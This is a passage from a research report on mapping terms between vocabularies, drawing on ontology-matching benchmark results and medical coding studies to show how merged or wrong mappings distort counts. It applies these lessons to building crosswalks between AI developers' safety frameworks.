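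Whether an inexact match is acceptable depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for patients with arthritis may not mind a code that is slightly too broad, but a similarly inexact match could mislead someone comparing two developers' capability thresholds.

### How the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative scores software

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run contests for matching software since 2004. It calls a crosswalk between two ontologies an alignment. The organisers publish pairs of vocabularies and have a reference crosswalk for each pair, usually one that experts made or checked. Developers submit a program, or only its output if the program needs unusual hardware. The organisers compare the output with the reference and calculate precision, recall and F-measure. A match that isn't in the reference counts as wrong, even if a reasonable person might defend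 it.

Twenty programs entered the 2025 Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, though few took part in every test. The results below are from Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*.

| Test | What programs had to match | F-measure from identical labels alone | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Mouse and human body parts | 0.766 | 0.941 (Matcha) |
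| Conference | Seven vocabularies for organising conferences, in 21 pairs | 0.53 | 0.65 (ALIN) |
| Digital humanities | Eight pairs of small specialist vocabularies | Not given | 0.64 on average (Matcha) |
| Complex matches, conference | One term with a combination of others | Not given | None correct (Matcha, the only entrant) |
| Beyond equivalence, product catalogues | Equivalent, broader, narrower and overlapping categories | Not given | 0.09 on average (MDMapper) |

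The anatomy test is large, with 2,744 terms for mice and 3,304 for people, but much of it is easy. A simple program that pairs identical labels finds 62% of the correct matches, and 99.7% of the pairs it proposes are correct. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) explains that experts had harmonised the two vocabularies by hand, so software can find many matches by comparing spelling. The terms are also technical and leave little room for interpretation.

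About 940 of the 1,516 matches in the reference have identical labels. Finding the other 570 or so requires synonyms, structure or outside knowledge, and Matcha found 82% of them. Its overall score was 0.941, the same as in 2024, while ALIN's rose from 0.851 to 0.912 (OAEI, 2025).

The conference test used vocabularies that different people had written to describe conference papers, reviewers and sessions. Pairing terms with identical names found only 41% of the correct matches, and about a quarter of the pairs were wrong. A shared name was therefore nearly conclusive evidence of a match in the anatomy test, but only moderately good evidence in this one. ALIN scored 0.65, a modest improvement on the 0.53 from pairing identical names. Agent-OM, which uses language models, came second on the anatomy test with 0.92 but scored only 0.61 on the conference test.

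People don't fully agree on the right answers for the conference test either. OAEI (2025) describes a version in which a group of people voted on each match in one of the reference crosswalks. When the organisers dropped every match with less than half the votes, the F-measure of a cautious program called LSMatch rose from 0.57 to 0.66, because it no longer lost points for missing matches that most people rejected. Its answers were the same in both cases.

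### Matches that are not one to one

A complex match links one term to a combination of terms. For example, one conference vocabulary might have the term "accepted paper", while another has only "paper", "decision" and "acceptance". The correct match for "accepted paper" is then a paper whose decision is an acceptance.

Matcha proposed several combinations in the conference test, but none was correct, partly because it joined categories directly to properties, such as "has decision", which the required format doesn't allow. On related conference tasks, where the organisers gave partial credit, Matcha scored between 0.40 and 0.59 on a measure that compares the structure of the answers as graphs, but zero every time on one that compares them as trees. Matcha may therefore have learned something about the terms, but its answers would have been of no use to someone who wanted a finished crosswalk.

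The "beyond equivalence" test, introduced in 2025, also covers broader, narrower and overlapping matches. Five of its ten tasks use industrial product catalogues, and the results depended heavily on what share of the correct matches were equivalent. In one pair of catalogues, about 64% of the correct matches were equivalent, and the best program scored 0.44. In another pair, fewer than 1% were equivalent and nearly all the rest were overlaps, and the best score was 0.002. Giving credit for getting part of the relation right raised the best average for the catalogues only from 0.09 to 0.13.

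Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that current programs struggle when two vocabularies differ in level of detail or point of view. Most of these programs were built to find equivalent terms, so their scores partly reflect being tested on a task they weren't designed for.

When vocabularies are small, one mistake can change a score a great deal. Some pairs in the digital humanities test have as few as six correct matches, and Matcha's results ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. The test's vocabularies are in W3C's SKOS format, and ALIN, which won the conference test, crashed on them.

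### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Having a person check the software's proposals might reduce its errors. The OAEI tests this with a simulated reviewer, a program that looks up each answer in the reference crosswalk but gives the wrong answer at a set rate. Two matching programs took part in 2025. The conference figures use an older reference crosswalk, so ALIN's score without a reviewer is 0.665 instead of 0.65.

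| Reviewer | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Never wrong | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

On the conference test, a perfect reviewer raises ALIN's score a lot, but a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time makes it lower than it would be with no reviewer. On the anatomy test, where ALIN already scores well, even a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time lowers its score slightly.

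Reviewer errors do so much damage because most of the matches ALIN sends for review are wrong. The published figures imply that only about 12 in every 100 are correct. A reviewer who errs 30% of the time approves roughly 8 of those 12 but also 26 of the 88 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the approved matches are correct.

Reviewer errors affect LogMap less than ALIN because LogMap relies less on the reviewer. In the conference test, the reviewer judged 246 possible matches for LogMap and more than 500 for ALIN. LogMap uses the answers only to filter its own candidates, while ALIN also adds new candidates as it goes. A team with unreliable reviewers would do better to follow LogMap's approach and ask them only about the doubtful cases.

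The simulated reviewer makes mistakes at random, but real people don't. An expert will almost never confuse a kidney with an ear but may repeatedly choose a concept that is too general, as the icon study found. A second reviewer can catch random errors but will approve mistakes that come from a habit both reviewers share.

### Language models as reviewers

Because expert time is expensive, *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) used language models as reviewers instead. LogMap matched the terms and passed only its uncertain cases to the model. Each prompt contained the two terms, the broader category of each and sometimes their synonyms, and the model answered whether the terms meant the same thing. One pair was "alveolus epithelium" from the mouse vocabulary and "Alveolar_Epithelium" from the human one.

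The team tried five models with six versions of the question on nine biomedical tasks. The best combination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a question that included synonyms, accepted an average of 82% of the correct matches and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap's own decisions on the same cases were little better than guesses, since it accepted 85% of the correct matches but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones. Overall, the model was about as useful as a simulated reviewer who errs 20% of the time.

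The finished crosswalks improved only slightly, from an average F-measure of 0.737 to 0.749. Precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, while recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683. The gain was small partly because LogMap sent the model roughly 1,000 matches per task, while the reference crosswalks had about 6,400 on average. The model couldn't recover a correct match that LogMap had never proposed. On a task linking an anatomy vocabulary to SNOMED CT, the model rejected more than half of the correct matches it was given, and the F-measure fell from 0.710 to 0.694.

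The reference crosswalks are public, so a model might have memorised them in training. To check, the team asked the model about pairs of terms, giving only their identification codes. Its answers were close to chance, which is some evidence against memorisation, although the model could have learned the matches in another form.

Matching terms with commercial models costs little. A thousand questions cost between one and four cents, and the main experiments cost less than $50 in total. Lushnei and colleagues chose cheap, fast models from 2025 or earlier, so a 20% error rate is a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 could do. They also tested only equivalence, a larger gap for anyone mapping safeguards, and left broader, narrower and complex matches to future work.

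OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) again lists tests of complex matches, reviewers who make mistakes, and relations other than equivalence, with results due at the end of September. It no longer lists conference organisation as a separate test, although other tests still use its vocabularies. The 2025 figures may therefore remain the most direct comparison between technical and everyday vocabularies for some time.

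### Which task AI safeguards resemble

None of the OAEI's tests uses AI safeguards, so their place among these tasks has to be inferred. They seem much closer to the conference test than to the anatomy test, because nobody has harmonised the developers' vocabularies by hand and the same name often means different things. A program that paired identical labels would wrongly link Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* with OpenAI's, and would miss the link between OpenAI's "Tier 2" and "High".

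Some safeguards also require complex matches. Anthropic's "ASL-3 protections" include several measures, so the nearest equivalent at another company would be a combination of measures.

The "beyond equivalence" test may be the most relevant because developers' misuse classifiers yield mostly broad matches and overlaps, the relations on which software did worst. A language model asked whether two classifiers "mean the same thing" could correctly answer no every time without helping anyone build a crosswalk. To help, it would have to say which relation holds and why, which people also find harder than choosing a target term.

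In other ways, safeguards should be easier to match. The MIT taxonomy has 23 subcategories, while SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so coders using the MIT taxonomy have fewer ways to disagree. Even so, the two people who labelled news reports with an extended version of that taxonomy agreed on only 66% of their labels. Some terms are also already standardised. If two developers refer to RAND Security Level 4, a match on the name is probably correct, as it usually is in anatomy.

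Checking every possible pair of safeguards would be a mistake, even though the lists are short enough for people to read in full. Suppose two companies each list 20 safeguards, and each safeguard has one true counterpart on the other list. Only 20 of the 400 possible pairs are then correct. A reviewer who misjudged a random 10% of pairs would approve about 18 correct pairs and 38 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the approved matches would be false. Real reviewers would do better, because most of the wrong pairs are obviously wrong. It would still be safer to have software or a first analyst narrow the list, so that reviewers can spend their time on the pairs that are hard to judge.

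As the medical trials suggest, two analysts could map a sample independently, compare their choices, write rules for the cases where they disagreed, and test the rules on a fresh sample. Going by the Swedish and nursing results, they may agree on only half to two thirds of the safeguards in the first round. The rules should cover the level of detail, where experts most often went wrong, as well as the choice of target. A rule such as "match the first measure named" would raise agreement immediately, but it would lose most of the meaning of a term like "ASL-3 protections".

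## What changes in the results when several terms are merged into one?

Merging several terms into one often leaves totals and averages almost unchanged, but it can change the figure for a single category by a third or more. Medical researchers have measured this by running the same analysis on patient records before and after mapping. Most of the mappings they tested were defensible but coarse, grouping several specific diagnoses under one broader concept.

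### The Charlson Comorbidity Index

The Charlson Comorbidity Index is a score built from a patient's other diseases. It gives points for 17 conditions, such as dementia, diabetes and cancer, and predicts which hospital patients will die within a year. Researchers often calculate it from insurance claims, using a standard list of ICD codes for each condition.

In *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022) translated these lists into SNOMED CT. They mapped every ICD code on the lists to a SNOMED CT concept, then mapped the concepts back to ICD codes. Clinical experts reviewed each concept for which the two sets of codes differed, considering whether the extra codes were relevant and how many patients the list would lose without the concept.

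The old and new lists covered 5,343 ICD codes between them and agreed on 4,648 (87%). The other 695 were discrepant.

| Cause of the discrepancy | ICD codes |
|---|---|
| Several ICD codes share one SNOMED CT concept, which adds a relevant condition | 138 |
| Several ICD codes share one SNOMED CT concept, which adds noise | 422 |
| The ICD code is obsolete and has no SNOMED CT mapping | 123 |
| The ICD code maps to a concept that is too general | 12 |

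Many-to-one mappings caused 560 of the 695 discrepancies. The study's abstract lists 213 of these as relevant, but the results section and its table both list 138. If two ICD codes map to the same concept and only one was on the original list, a search for the concept also finds patients with the other code.

Merging terms sometimes improves the results. The original list of codes for cerebrovascular disease omitted those for persistent migraine aura with cerebral infarction (a stroke caused by a blocked blood supply). These codes map to the general concept "cerebral infarction", so the new list includes patients whom the old one missed.

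The concept "disorder of kidney due to diabetes mellitus" added noise because fifteen ICD codes map to it, and only seven of them were on the original list for diabetes with chronic complications. The other eight include codes for kidney disease in people whose diabetes was caused by a drug or chemical.

Fortin and colleagues scored 1.1 million patients from 2013, when American hospitals used ICD-9, and 1.6 million from 2018, when they used ICD-10.

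| Patients | Average score, ICD lists | Average score, SNOMED CT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, 2013 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| Private insurance, 2013 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Medicaid, 2018 | 3.91 | 4.04 |
| Private insurance, 2018 | 4.43 | 4.55 |

The averages rose by 0.12 to 0.15 points, which is small given the scores' standard deviation of 3.6 to 4. The new scores predicted deaths about as well as the old ones. In the 2013 Medicaid data, the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived was 72.5% with the new lists and 72.3% with the old.

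The counts for some individual conditions changed much more. Among Medicaid patients in 2013, the number with dementia rose by 37%, from 26,351 to 36,021, or from 8% to 11% of patients. The count for diabetes with chronic complications rose by 23%, while the counts for heart attacks, peptic ulcers and HIV didn't change.

The two dementia lists differed by only four ICD-9 codes, while the new diabetes list gained 211 codes across both versions of ICD. The number of differing codes is a poor guide to their effect on the results, because that effect depends on how often doctors use them. The experts judged all four dementia codes relevant, so the higher dementia figure from the longer list may be more accurate. But a researcher who compared it with an older study could report a rise in dementia that came entirely from the change of list.

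The total score hides such changes because it combines 17 conditions. Three more dementia diagnoses per 100 patients, at one point each, would raise the average score by only 0.03. Fortin and colleagues found no significant difference even for dementia, because they counted groups as balanced if they differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. That standard is reasonable for checking whether two groups are similar overall, but too lenient for someone studying dementia.

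### Translating a list or building a new one

*Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found much smaller errors in patient cohorts, the groups of patients that a disease definition selects. The study used nine published definitions, each a list of ICD-9 codes. A patient with any code on the list counted as having the disease. The researchers ran the original lists on the unmapped records of a New York hospital system with over 5 million patients, then ran SNOMED CT versions of the lists on the mapped records and compared the patients selected.

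The team made some of the SNOMED CT lists automatically by replacing each ICD code with the concept it mapped to. Some of these lists also included narrower concepts. The team built other lists by hand, choosing concepts to suit the purpose of the definition. The team measured error as the number of patients wrongly included or missed, divided by the number who belonged in the cohort.

The best hand-built lists had errors of at most 0.26%, and four of the nine definitions translated perfectly. The automatic lists had errors of up to 10%, except for one with an error above 250%. That list included every narrower concept under rheumatoid arthritis, which added 25,151 wrong patients to a cohort that should have had 9,793.

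The definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder shows why the methods differed. It included a general ICD-9 code for attention deficit disorder in childhood but excluded the more specific code for cases without hyperactivity. Both codes map to the same SNOMED CT concept, so no SNOMED CT list could separate them. The automatic lists kept the concept and wrongly included 1,362 patients. The hand-built list dropped it and missed only 19 patients, because hospitals can't bill for the general code and rarely use it. Choosing the smaller error required knowledge of American billing that the mapping didn't contain.

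A new list can also correct gaps in the old one. One definition identified patients with heart failure so that researchers could exclude them from a study. A hand-built list that imitated the original missed 1,332 of 75,958 patients, because the original looked under only one ICD heading. A list built for the original purpose, from three broad concepts and everything beneath them, missed nobody. The automatic list with every narrower concept also did perfectly here, though the same method had failed badly on rheumatoid arthritis. The type of heart failure didn't matter for excluding patients, so the task needed a broad category.

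These hand-built lists show what careful work can achieve, and a typical hospital might do worse. The same team wrote both the lists and the standard for judging them, and spent between an hour and two days on each definition. The team's errors were still small compared with those already in medical records, for which Hripcsak and colleagues cite a 14% rate of erroneous diagnosis codes.

A larger test had more mixed results. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* covers 276 disease definitions written in Read, an older British vocabulary. The researchers could represent each of 257 definitions with a single SNOMED CT concept and everything beneath it. They compared the patients found this way with those found using the list translated from Read. The F-measure was above 0.9 for 135 definitions, but only 29 of these selected identical patients. The other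 122 agreed less well, though some of the new definitions may have been better than the old ones.

### Why both studies can be right

Fortin and colleagues found that 13% of codes were discrepant, while Hripcsak and colleagues found errors in at most 0.26% of patients. The first figure is a share of codes, so a code that nobody uses counts as much as one that appears in a million records. None of the 123 obsolete codes in the Charlson study appeared in any patient's record. Many patients also have several codes for one disease, so a list that lacks one of those codes can still identify the patient.

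If 13 of the 100 codes in a list are discrepant, they might still change the classification of only 20 out of 10,000 patients, or 0.2%.

The dementia and diabetes figures need another explanation, because the number of patients changed too. Hripcsak and colleagues tried to reproduce a fixed standard and counted every departure as an error. Fortin and colleagues kept additional codes that their experts thought worthwhile, so some of the change was deliberate. The conditions Fortin and colleagues studied were also harder to translate. "Diabetes with chronic complications" covers many diagnoses that SNOMED CT arranges differently, while appendicitis has a single clear counterpart.

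Both studies identify many-to-one mappings as the main cause of the differences, and both relied on experts to limit their effect. Fortin and colleagues mention an earlier SNOMED CT version of the Charlson index that differed much more from the ICD lists. For several conditions, more than 5% of all patients were on one version's list but not the other's.

### One query for many hospitals

Researchers accept some loss of detail because a shared vocabulary lets them run one query on records from many hospitals. The OMOP common data model makes this possible by giving every participating database the same tables and standard codes. American hospitals might record a diagnosis in ICD-10, British ones in Read and Korean ones in a national version of ICD, but all of these codes map to SNOMED CT. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets,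 Korsik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OHDSI research network has 544 OMOP data sources in 54 countries.

Patients' records can stay where they are if each site runs the same program on its own database and shares only combined results, as in the British study *Patterns and potential indications of WHO AWaRe Watch antibiotic use*. The study's network, described in *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)*, covers 57 million people through seven data partners.

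This scale is particularly useful for rare diseases. An earlier study at a single medical centre found that the diabetes drug semaglutide was associated with a fourfold risk of NAION, a loss of blood supply to the optic nerve that can damage sight. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.3. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (Cai, Hribar and colleagues, 2025) used 14 OHDSI databases covering 37.1 million adults with type 2 diabetes, including 810,390 new semaglutide users. Among those users, there were only 14.5 cases of NAION per 100,000 person-years, so one hospital would see very few.

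Cai and colleagues compared patients' risk on semaglutide with the same patients' risk off it, and found that the rate was 32% higher on the drug (interval 14% to 54%). This increase is much smaller than the first study suggested, and the estimate is more precise.

The result also depended on how strictly the team defined the disease. The loose definition required one diagnosis code for ischaemic optic neuropathy, and the strict one required a second within 90 days. This diagnosis is broader than the disease because it also covers cases caused by inflamed arteries. The team removed many of those by excluding patients with two codes for giant cell arteritis, the usual cause of such cases.

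| Measure | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of likely cases found (recall) | 73% | 33% |
| Share of selected patients likely to have the disease (precision) | 71% | 88% |
| Risk on semaglutide relative to empagliflozin, another diabetes drug | 1.44 (0.78 to 2.68) | 2.27 (1.16 to 4.46) |

The difference between the drugs was statistically significant only under the strict definition. The intervals overlap widely, so chance could explain the gap between the two estimates. But a team that used only the strict definition would have reported a different conclusion about empagliflozin than a team that used only the loose one.

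A common vocabulary also doesn't make hospitals record the same things. Ostropolets and colleagues examined 22 data sources after mapping and found that only 95 of 742,337 standard codes appeared in all of them, while 36% appeared in only one. Two sources had 1.3 billion records under "Temperature", while nine had 34 million under "Body temperature". A query for either code alone would miss many readings.

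Results can also change over time. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 stored definitions of patient groups against later versions of the OHDSI vocabularies and found that 343 had changed in some way.

### How much merging is useful

Some merging can improve an analysis. *Evaluating phecodes, clinical classification software, and ICD-9-CM codes* (Wei, Bastarache and colleagues, 2017) tested three levels of detail in disease coding on 440 known links between genetic variants and diseases. ICD-9 was the most detailed. Phecodes combine ICD codes into categories meant for genetic research, and the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) uses still broader groups.

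| Vocabulary | Exact matches for 100 common diseases | Known genetic links found, of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 | 53 | 143 |
| Phecodes | 83 | 153 |
| CCS | 32 | 139 |

ICD-9 has separate codes for current breast cancer and a history of breast cancer. An analysis that used only the code for current cancer would put survivors in the healthy comparison group. Merging the two codes prevents this. CCS also merges them, but it also combines ulcerative colitis with Crohn's disease, which should stay separate. Analyses using CCS usually identified more patients than those using the other two vocabularies, but they found the fewest genetic links.

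The differences in genetic links are small, and Wei and colleagues had developed the phecodes themselves. Phecodes also come with rules for choosing healthy comparison patients, which may explain part of their advantage.

Kidney specialists have found that phecodes can be too broad for their work. Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in transformation*, mapped 558 kidney-related ICD codes to 87 phecodes. Three specialists rated how well each phecode's label preserved the meaning of the original diagnosis, and 39% of the mappings were rated poor. Among phecodes that combined at least ten ICD codes, only 6% of the mappings were rated good. Some one-to-one mappings were also poor, because a phecode can be too broad even if only one ICD code maps to it.

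Nestor and colleagues give an example of how the poor mappings could change genetic findings. IgA nephropathy and membranous nephropathy, two kidney diseases with different causes and treatments, can end up in the same phecode. A gene that affects only one of them would then be harder to detect. Nestor and colleagues didn't test whether the mappings changed any findings.

### When coarse merging is harmless

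Merging terms does no harm if every term in a category would receive the same answer to the question being asked. Nestor and colleagues consider phecodes acceptable for recording whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, but advise more detail for rare diseases, subtypes, and the difference between acute and chronic illness. In the Charlson study, one SNOMED CT concept combined heart and kidney disease with and without heart failure. That concept would have been adequate for counting kidney patients, but it could not be used to identify heart failure.

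Merging terms that need different answers may still do little damage if the wrongly included cases are rare, or if the result is a total with many parts. The Charlson score is such a total, but the dementia count is not.

Comparisons between groups need more care. Suppose a disease affects 20 in 100,000 people on one drug and 10 in 100,000 on another. If a coarse code adds 10 unrelated cases per 100,000 to each group, the figures become 30 and 20. The difference is still 10, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, which hides part of the real effect. If most of the unrelated cases were added to the second group instead, the drugs could look almost equal, or their ranking could reverse. Uneven errors can also create an apparent effect where none exists.

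Keeping the original terms makes mistakes easier to repair. OMOP databases store the original code beside the standard one, so a researcher can return to the original if the standard code is too broad. OHDSI has also begun to label its mappings in the SSSOM format, so researchers can find broad matches, which lose detail, before relying on them. Ostropolets and colleagues report that 83% of the 142,113 mappings labelled so far are exact and 17% are broad.

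### Counting filters and comparing them

A single category called "output filter" is enough to count how many of twelve AI developers check their models' answers, whether they use a prompted classifier, a custom-trained one or a probe. The analyst still has to confirm that each developer uses its filter, since a tool that a developer merely offers to others, such as ShieldGemma, doesn't belong in the count. With only twelve developers, one such mistake would change the share that filter outputs by about eight percentage points.

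A category that groups several developers' filters can't show whose filter is stronger, and adding more developers to the table wouldn't help. To compare the filters, an analyst would need to test each one on the same set of answers.

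## How do mapping errors arise and spread?

Most documented mapping errors start when a person or a program links one term to a target that is wrong or too vague. The damage grows when other people reuse the link. They may chain it to a second mapping, treat the two terms as identical, merge whole vocabularies, or keep using it after one of the vocabularies has changed. Nearly all the good evidence comes from medicine. In the clearest case, software used by British doctors may have miscalculated patients' risk of heart disease for seven years.

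These errors differ from the losses caused by deliberately grouping several diagnoses under one heading, which can be a sensible choice.

### Wrong and vague targets

Part of a phrase can mislead matching software. *Computer-Interpretable Domain Knowledge for Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Vos, Vagliano and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A program took each drug's uses, side effects and contraindications (conditions in which a patient shouldn't take the drug) from a Dutch medicines guide and matched them to SNOMED CT concepts with similar wording.

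In one case the program linked "diabetes type 1" to sialidosis type 1, a rare inherited disease, because both names contain "type 1". In another it linked the same phrase to plain "diabetes", which is correct but leaves out the type. Two medical experts found such errors by checking 528 of the program's mappings against the original text.

| Type of error | Example | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
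| Target too general | "Diabetes type 1" linked to "diabetes" | 87 | 51% |
| Wrong target | "Diabetes type 1" linked to "sialidosis type 1" | 45 | 26% |
| Irrelevant words matched | "A frequent side effect is hypertension" linked to "side effect" | 29 | 17% |
| Separate terms run together | "Nausea, vomiting" treated as one term | 11 | 6% |

Some of the vague targets were unavoidable because SNOMED CT had no concept as specific as the Dutch text. The similarity scores didn't reliably identify the bad links, since even a wrong match could have a perfect score.

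The program did worst on contraindications, where a mistake could be dangerous. Its precision was 0.84 for side effects but only 0.63 for contraindications, and it found fewer than half of the contraindications in the text. These figures are rough, because only 30 of the mappings in the sample were contraindications.

The errors carried over into the finished graph's answers. The team tested the graph with 24 questions, such as which diabetes drugs are contraindicated in chronic kidney disease. It answered five fully, 18 partly and one not at all, and bad links from the matching program contributed to nine of the partial answers. The team later added missing terms to its list of kidney conditions. But the experts had checked only 1.25% of the extracted paragraphs, so the rest probably contain many similar errors. Vos and colleagues conclude that the graph isn't ready for clinical use.

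People also choose poor targets, often because the source term leaves out information they need. Many laboratories label their tests with LOINC, a vocabulary whose codes each combine six attributes, including the substance measured and the type of sample. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* explains that laboratories rarely keep all this information in one place. A test called "glucose" might use blood or urine, and the coder has to look elsewhere to find out which.

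Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding laboratory testing data*, compared the LOINC codes used at five American medical centres with those recommended by the manufacturers of the testing equipment. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests, or 41%. Two centres had coded a test for urea nitrogen as mass per volume, while the manufacturer's code was for moles per volume. The same amount of urea nitrogen is 14 in milligrams per decilitre but about 5 in millimoles per litre.

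Not every mismatch was an error. One centre used a calcium code for urine collected over 24 hours, while the manufacturer recommended a code for urine in general. The centre may well have been right, since a manufacturer can't know how a patient's sample was collected. The *LIDR White Paper*, from the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), notes that the comparison didn't assess whether the codes were correct, and that the centres' codes were often only less specific. It also cites a study of blood-clotting and heart tests in which laboratories chose the correct code 80.4% of the time. At least for those tests, an error rate of around a fifth is therefore a better guide than 41%.

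Cholan and colleagues don't report whether the centres corrected their codes. Requiring laboratories to use a published list of codes may help prevent errors. The US government had done this for COVID-19 tests, and 11 of 14 codes for those tests matched in their study, compared with 184 of 317 (58%) for other tests. Fourteen tests are too few to show that the list made the difference, and the pandemic had given laboratories other reasons to take care.

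### How two codes misclassified thousands of patients

A wrong link does the most damage when the source term is common. UK Biobank holds research data on the health of half a million volunteers, including family doctors' records for 230,106 of them. In *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes*, Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues (2022) used published mapping files to translate the Read codes in these records to ICD-10. After translation, 21,173 patients appeared to have disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, a group of rare inherited diseases, compared with 28 in the hospital records.

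Most of the extra patients had osteoarthritis. For two Read codes that cover it, the mapping file listed several possible ICD-10 targets, including one for amino-acid disorders, and the automatic method kept all of them. The link probably exists because one of these disorders, alkaptonuria, damages the joints. The method therefore recorded everyone with osteoarthritis as also having a very rare disease. When the team removed the wrong links, the count fell to 51, close to the 43 it got from mapping the codes by hand.

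The team noticed the error because it had a second set of records to compare with, and because the disease was so rare. An extra 21,000 cases of high blood pressure would have been much harder to notice. For AI safeguards, the closest equivalent to a second set of records is the developer's own description of each measure, so a crosswalk should keep that description.

The mapping file gave each link a status, such as exact, more general than the source, or in need of checking. Keeping only the links with reliable statuses reduced imprecise mappings from 31% to 21%, but left a quarter of the codes with no target. When the team filled those gaps with the less reliable links, the share of imprecise mappings rose to 27%.

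Two curators independently mapped a random sample of 1,313 Read codes to the American version of ICD-10, and even by hand they found a precise match for only 60.6%. For another 31.4%, the only suitable target was more general. Sometimes the curators had to choose between a target that was too broad and one that was too narrow. Stroganov and colleagues advise using the broad one for counting patients, because a narrow one can assign people to a specific disease they may not have.

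### Chains of mappings

When two vocabularies have no good direct mapping, one option is to go through a third. Stroganov and colleagues tried mapping between Read codes and ICD-10 through SNOMED CT, because many SNOMED CT concepts refer to a Read code and some also refer to an ICD-10 code. They compared the results with the curators' mappings.

| Route from Read to ICD-10 | Codes imprecise, incorrect or missing |
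|---|---|
| Direct, automatic | 31% |
| Through SNOMED CT, with the first step curated by hand | 48.2% |
| Through SNOMED CT, with both steps automatic | 65.9% |

The fully automatic chain failed mostly by finding no ICD-10 code, which happened for 43.4% of the terms. Retired concepts are a likely reason, because SNOMED CT's own links mapped 42% of the newer Read codes to inactive concepts. When curators checked the first step by hand, they replaced these with current concepts. This helped, but weaknesses in the second step still left nearly half of the codes imprecise or missing.

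The three figures aren't perfectly comparable because SNOMED CT has no links for the older version of the Read codes, so the fully automatic chain could cover only 790 of the 1,313 codes in the sample. The gap between the direct route and the hand-curated chain is more reliable evidence that the indirect route itself made the mappings worse.

A simple calculation shows why chains lose accuracy. If 90% of the links in each of two mappings are correct, the expected accuracy of the chain is:

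0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

A third mapping of the same quality would reduce the chain's accuracy to about 73%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a second error never cancels out the first. The accuracy of a chain of two mappings could still be 90% if both fail on the same difficult terms, but would be only 80% if they always fail on different ones. A chain can also produce a bad match when every link is correct, if the links are only close matches.

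Comparing two AI developers through a common taxonomy also requires two links, one from each developer's term to the shared category. An analyst who maps each developer's terms with 90% accuracy may reasonably report that one entry in ten is wrong, but under the same assumptions, about one in five comparisons between the developers would depend on at least one wrong link.

### Links that treat two things as identical

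People who publish databases on the web often connect them with a relation called "same as". This relation is stronger than an exact match between two search terms because it means that two names refer to the same thing, so software can copy every fact about one to the other. Suppose "Paris" means the city in one database and the whole metropolitan area in another. If someone links the two as the same, Paris can end up listed with two very different populations.

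Halpin, Hayes and colleagues (2010) found in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same* that people also used identity links for things that were only similar or closely related. Identity, like an exact match, passes along a chain of links, so one false link in the middle can merge two large groups of names.

*Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (Raad, Beek and colleagues, 2018) uses this pattern to look for errors. A link looks suspicious if it is one of very few connecting two groups of names, each with many links within it. Users can ignore the suspicious links, but only the people who publish a database can correct it.

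A correctly used code can also mislead readers who assume that all results under it are comparable. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* describes six tests that properly shared LOINC codes but gave strikingly different values at the two sites, because the manufacturers had not calibrated them to a common standard. A doctor who put a patient's results from both sites on one graph might mistake the difference between laboratories for a change in the patient's health.

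### Categories that cannot have members

Merging vocabularies can create contradictions that people would miss if they checked one link at a time. Suppose one AI developer classes identity checks as a staff procedure and another classes them as software. An analyst records the two terms as an exact match, but the merged taxonomy has a rule that nothing can be both a staff procedure and software. Every identity check must now be both, so under the merged taxonomy no identity checks can exist, even though each developer's vocabulary made sense on its own.

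In *Logic-Based Assessment of the Compatibility of UMLS Ontology Sources* (2011), Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues found such impossible categories when they merged medical vocabularies through the links in UMLS. They used a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, to find the conflicts and proposed methods for repairing them.

This kind of repair makes the merged vocabulary consistent, but not necessarily correct. Either removing the match between the two identity checks or moving one of them to a different category would end the contradiction. Someone who knows what the developers actually do has to decide which is right.

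A reasoner can find these conflicts only if the vocabularies state which categories exclude each other. AI developers' frameworks are written in ordinary prose and rarely contain such rules. A reasoner might therefore find no contradictions in a crosswalk between two frameworks even if many of the matches were wrong.

### Changes of version

A correct mapping can become wrong when one of the vocabularies changes, as with matches to Anthropic's old AI Safety Levels. The best-studied example is the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 14,000 to 68,000.

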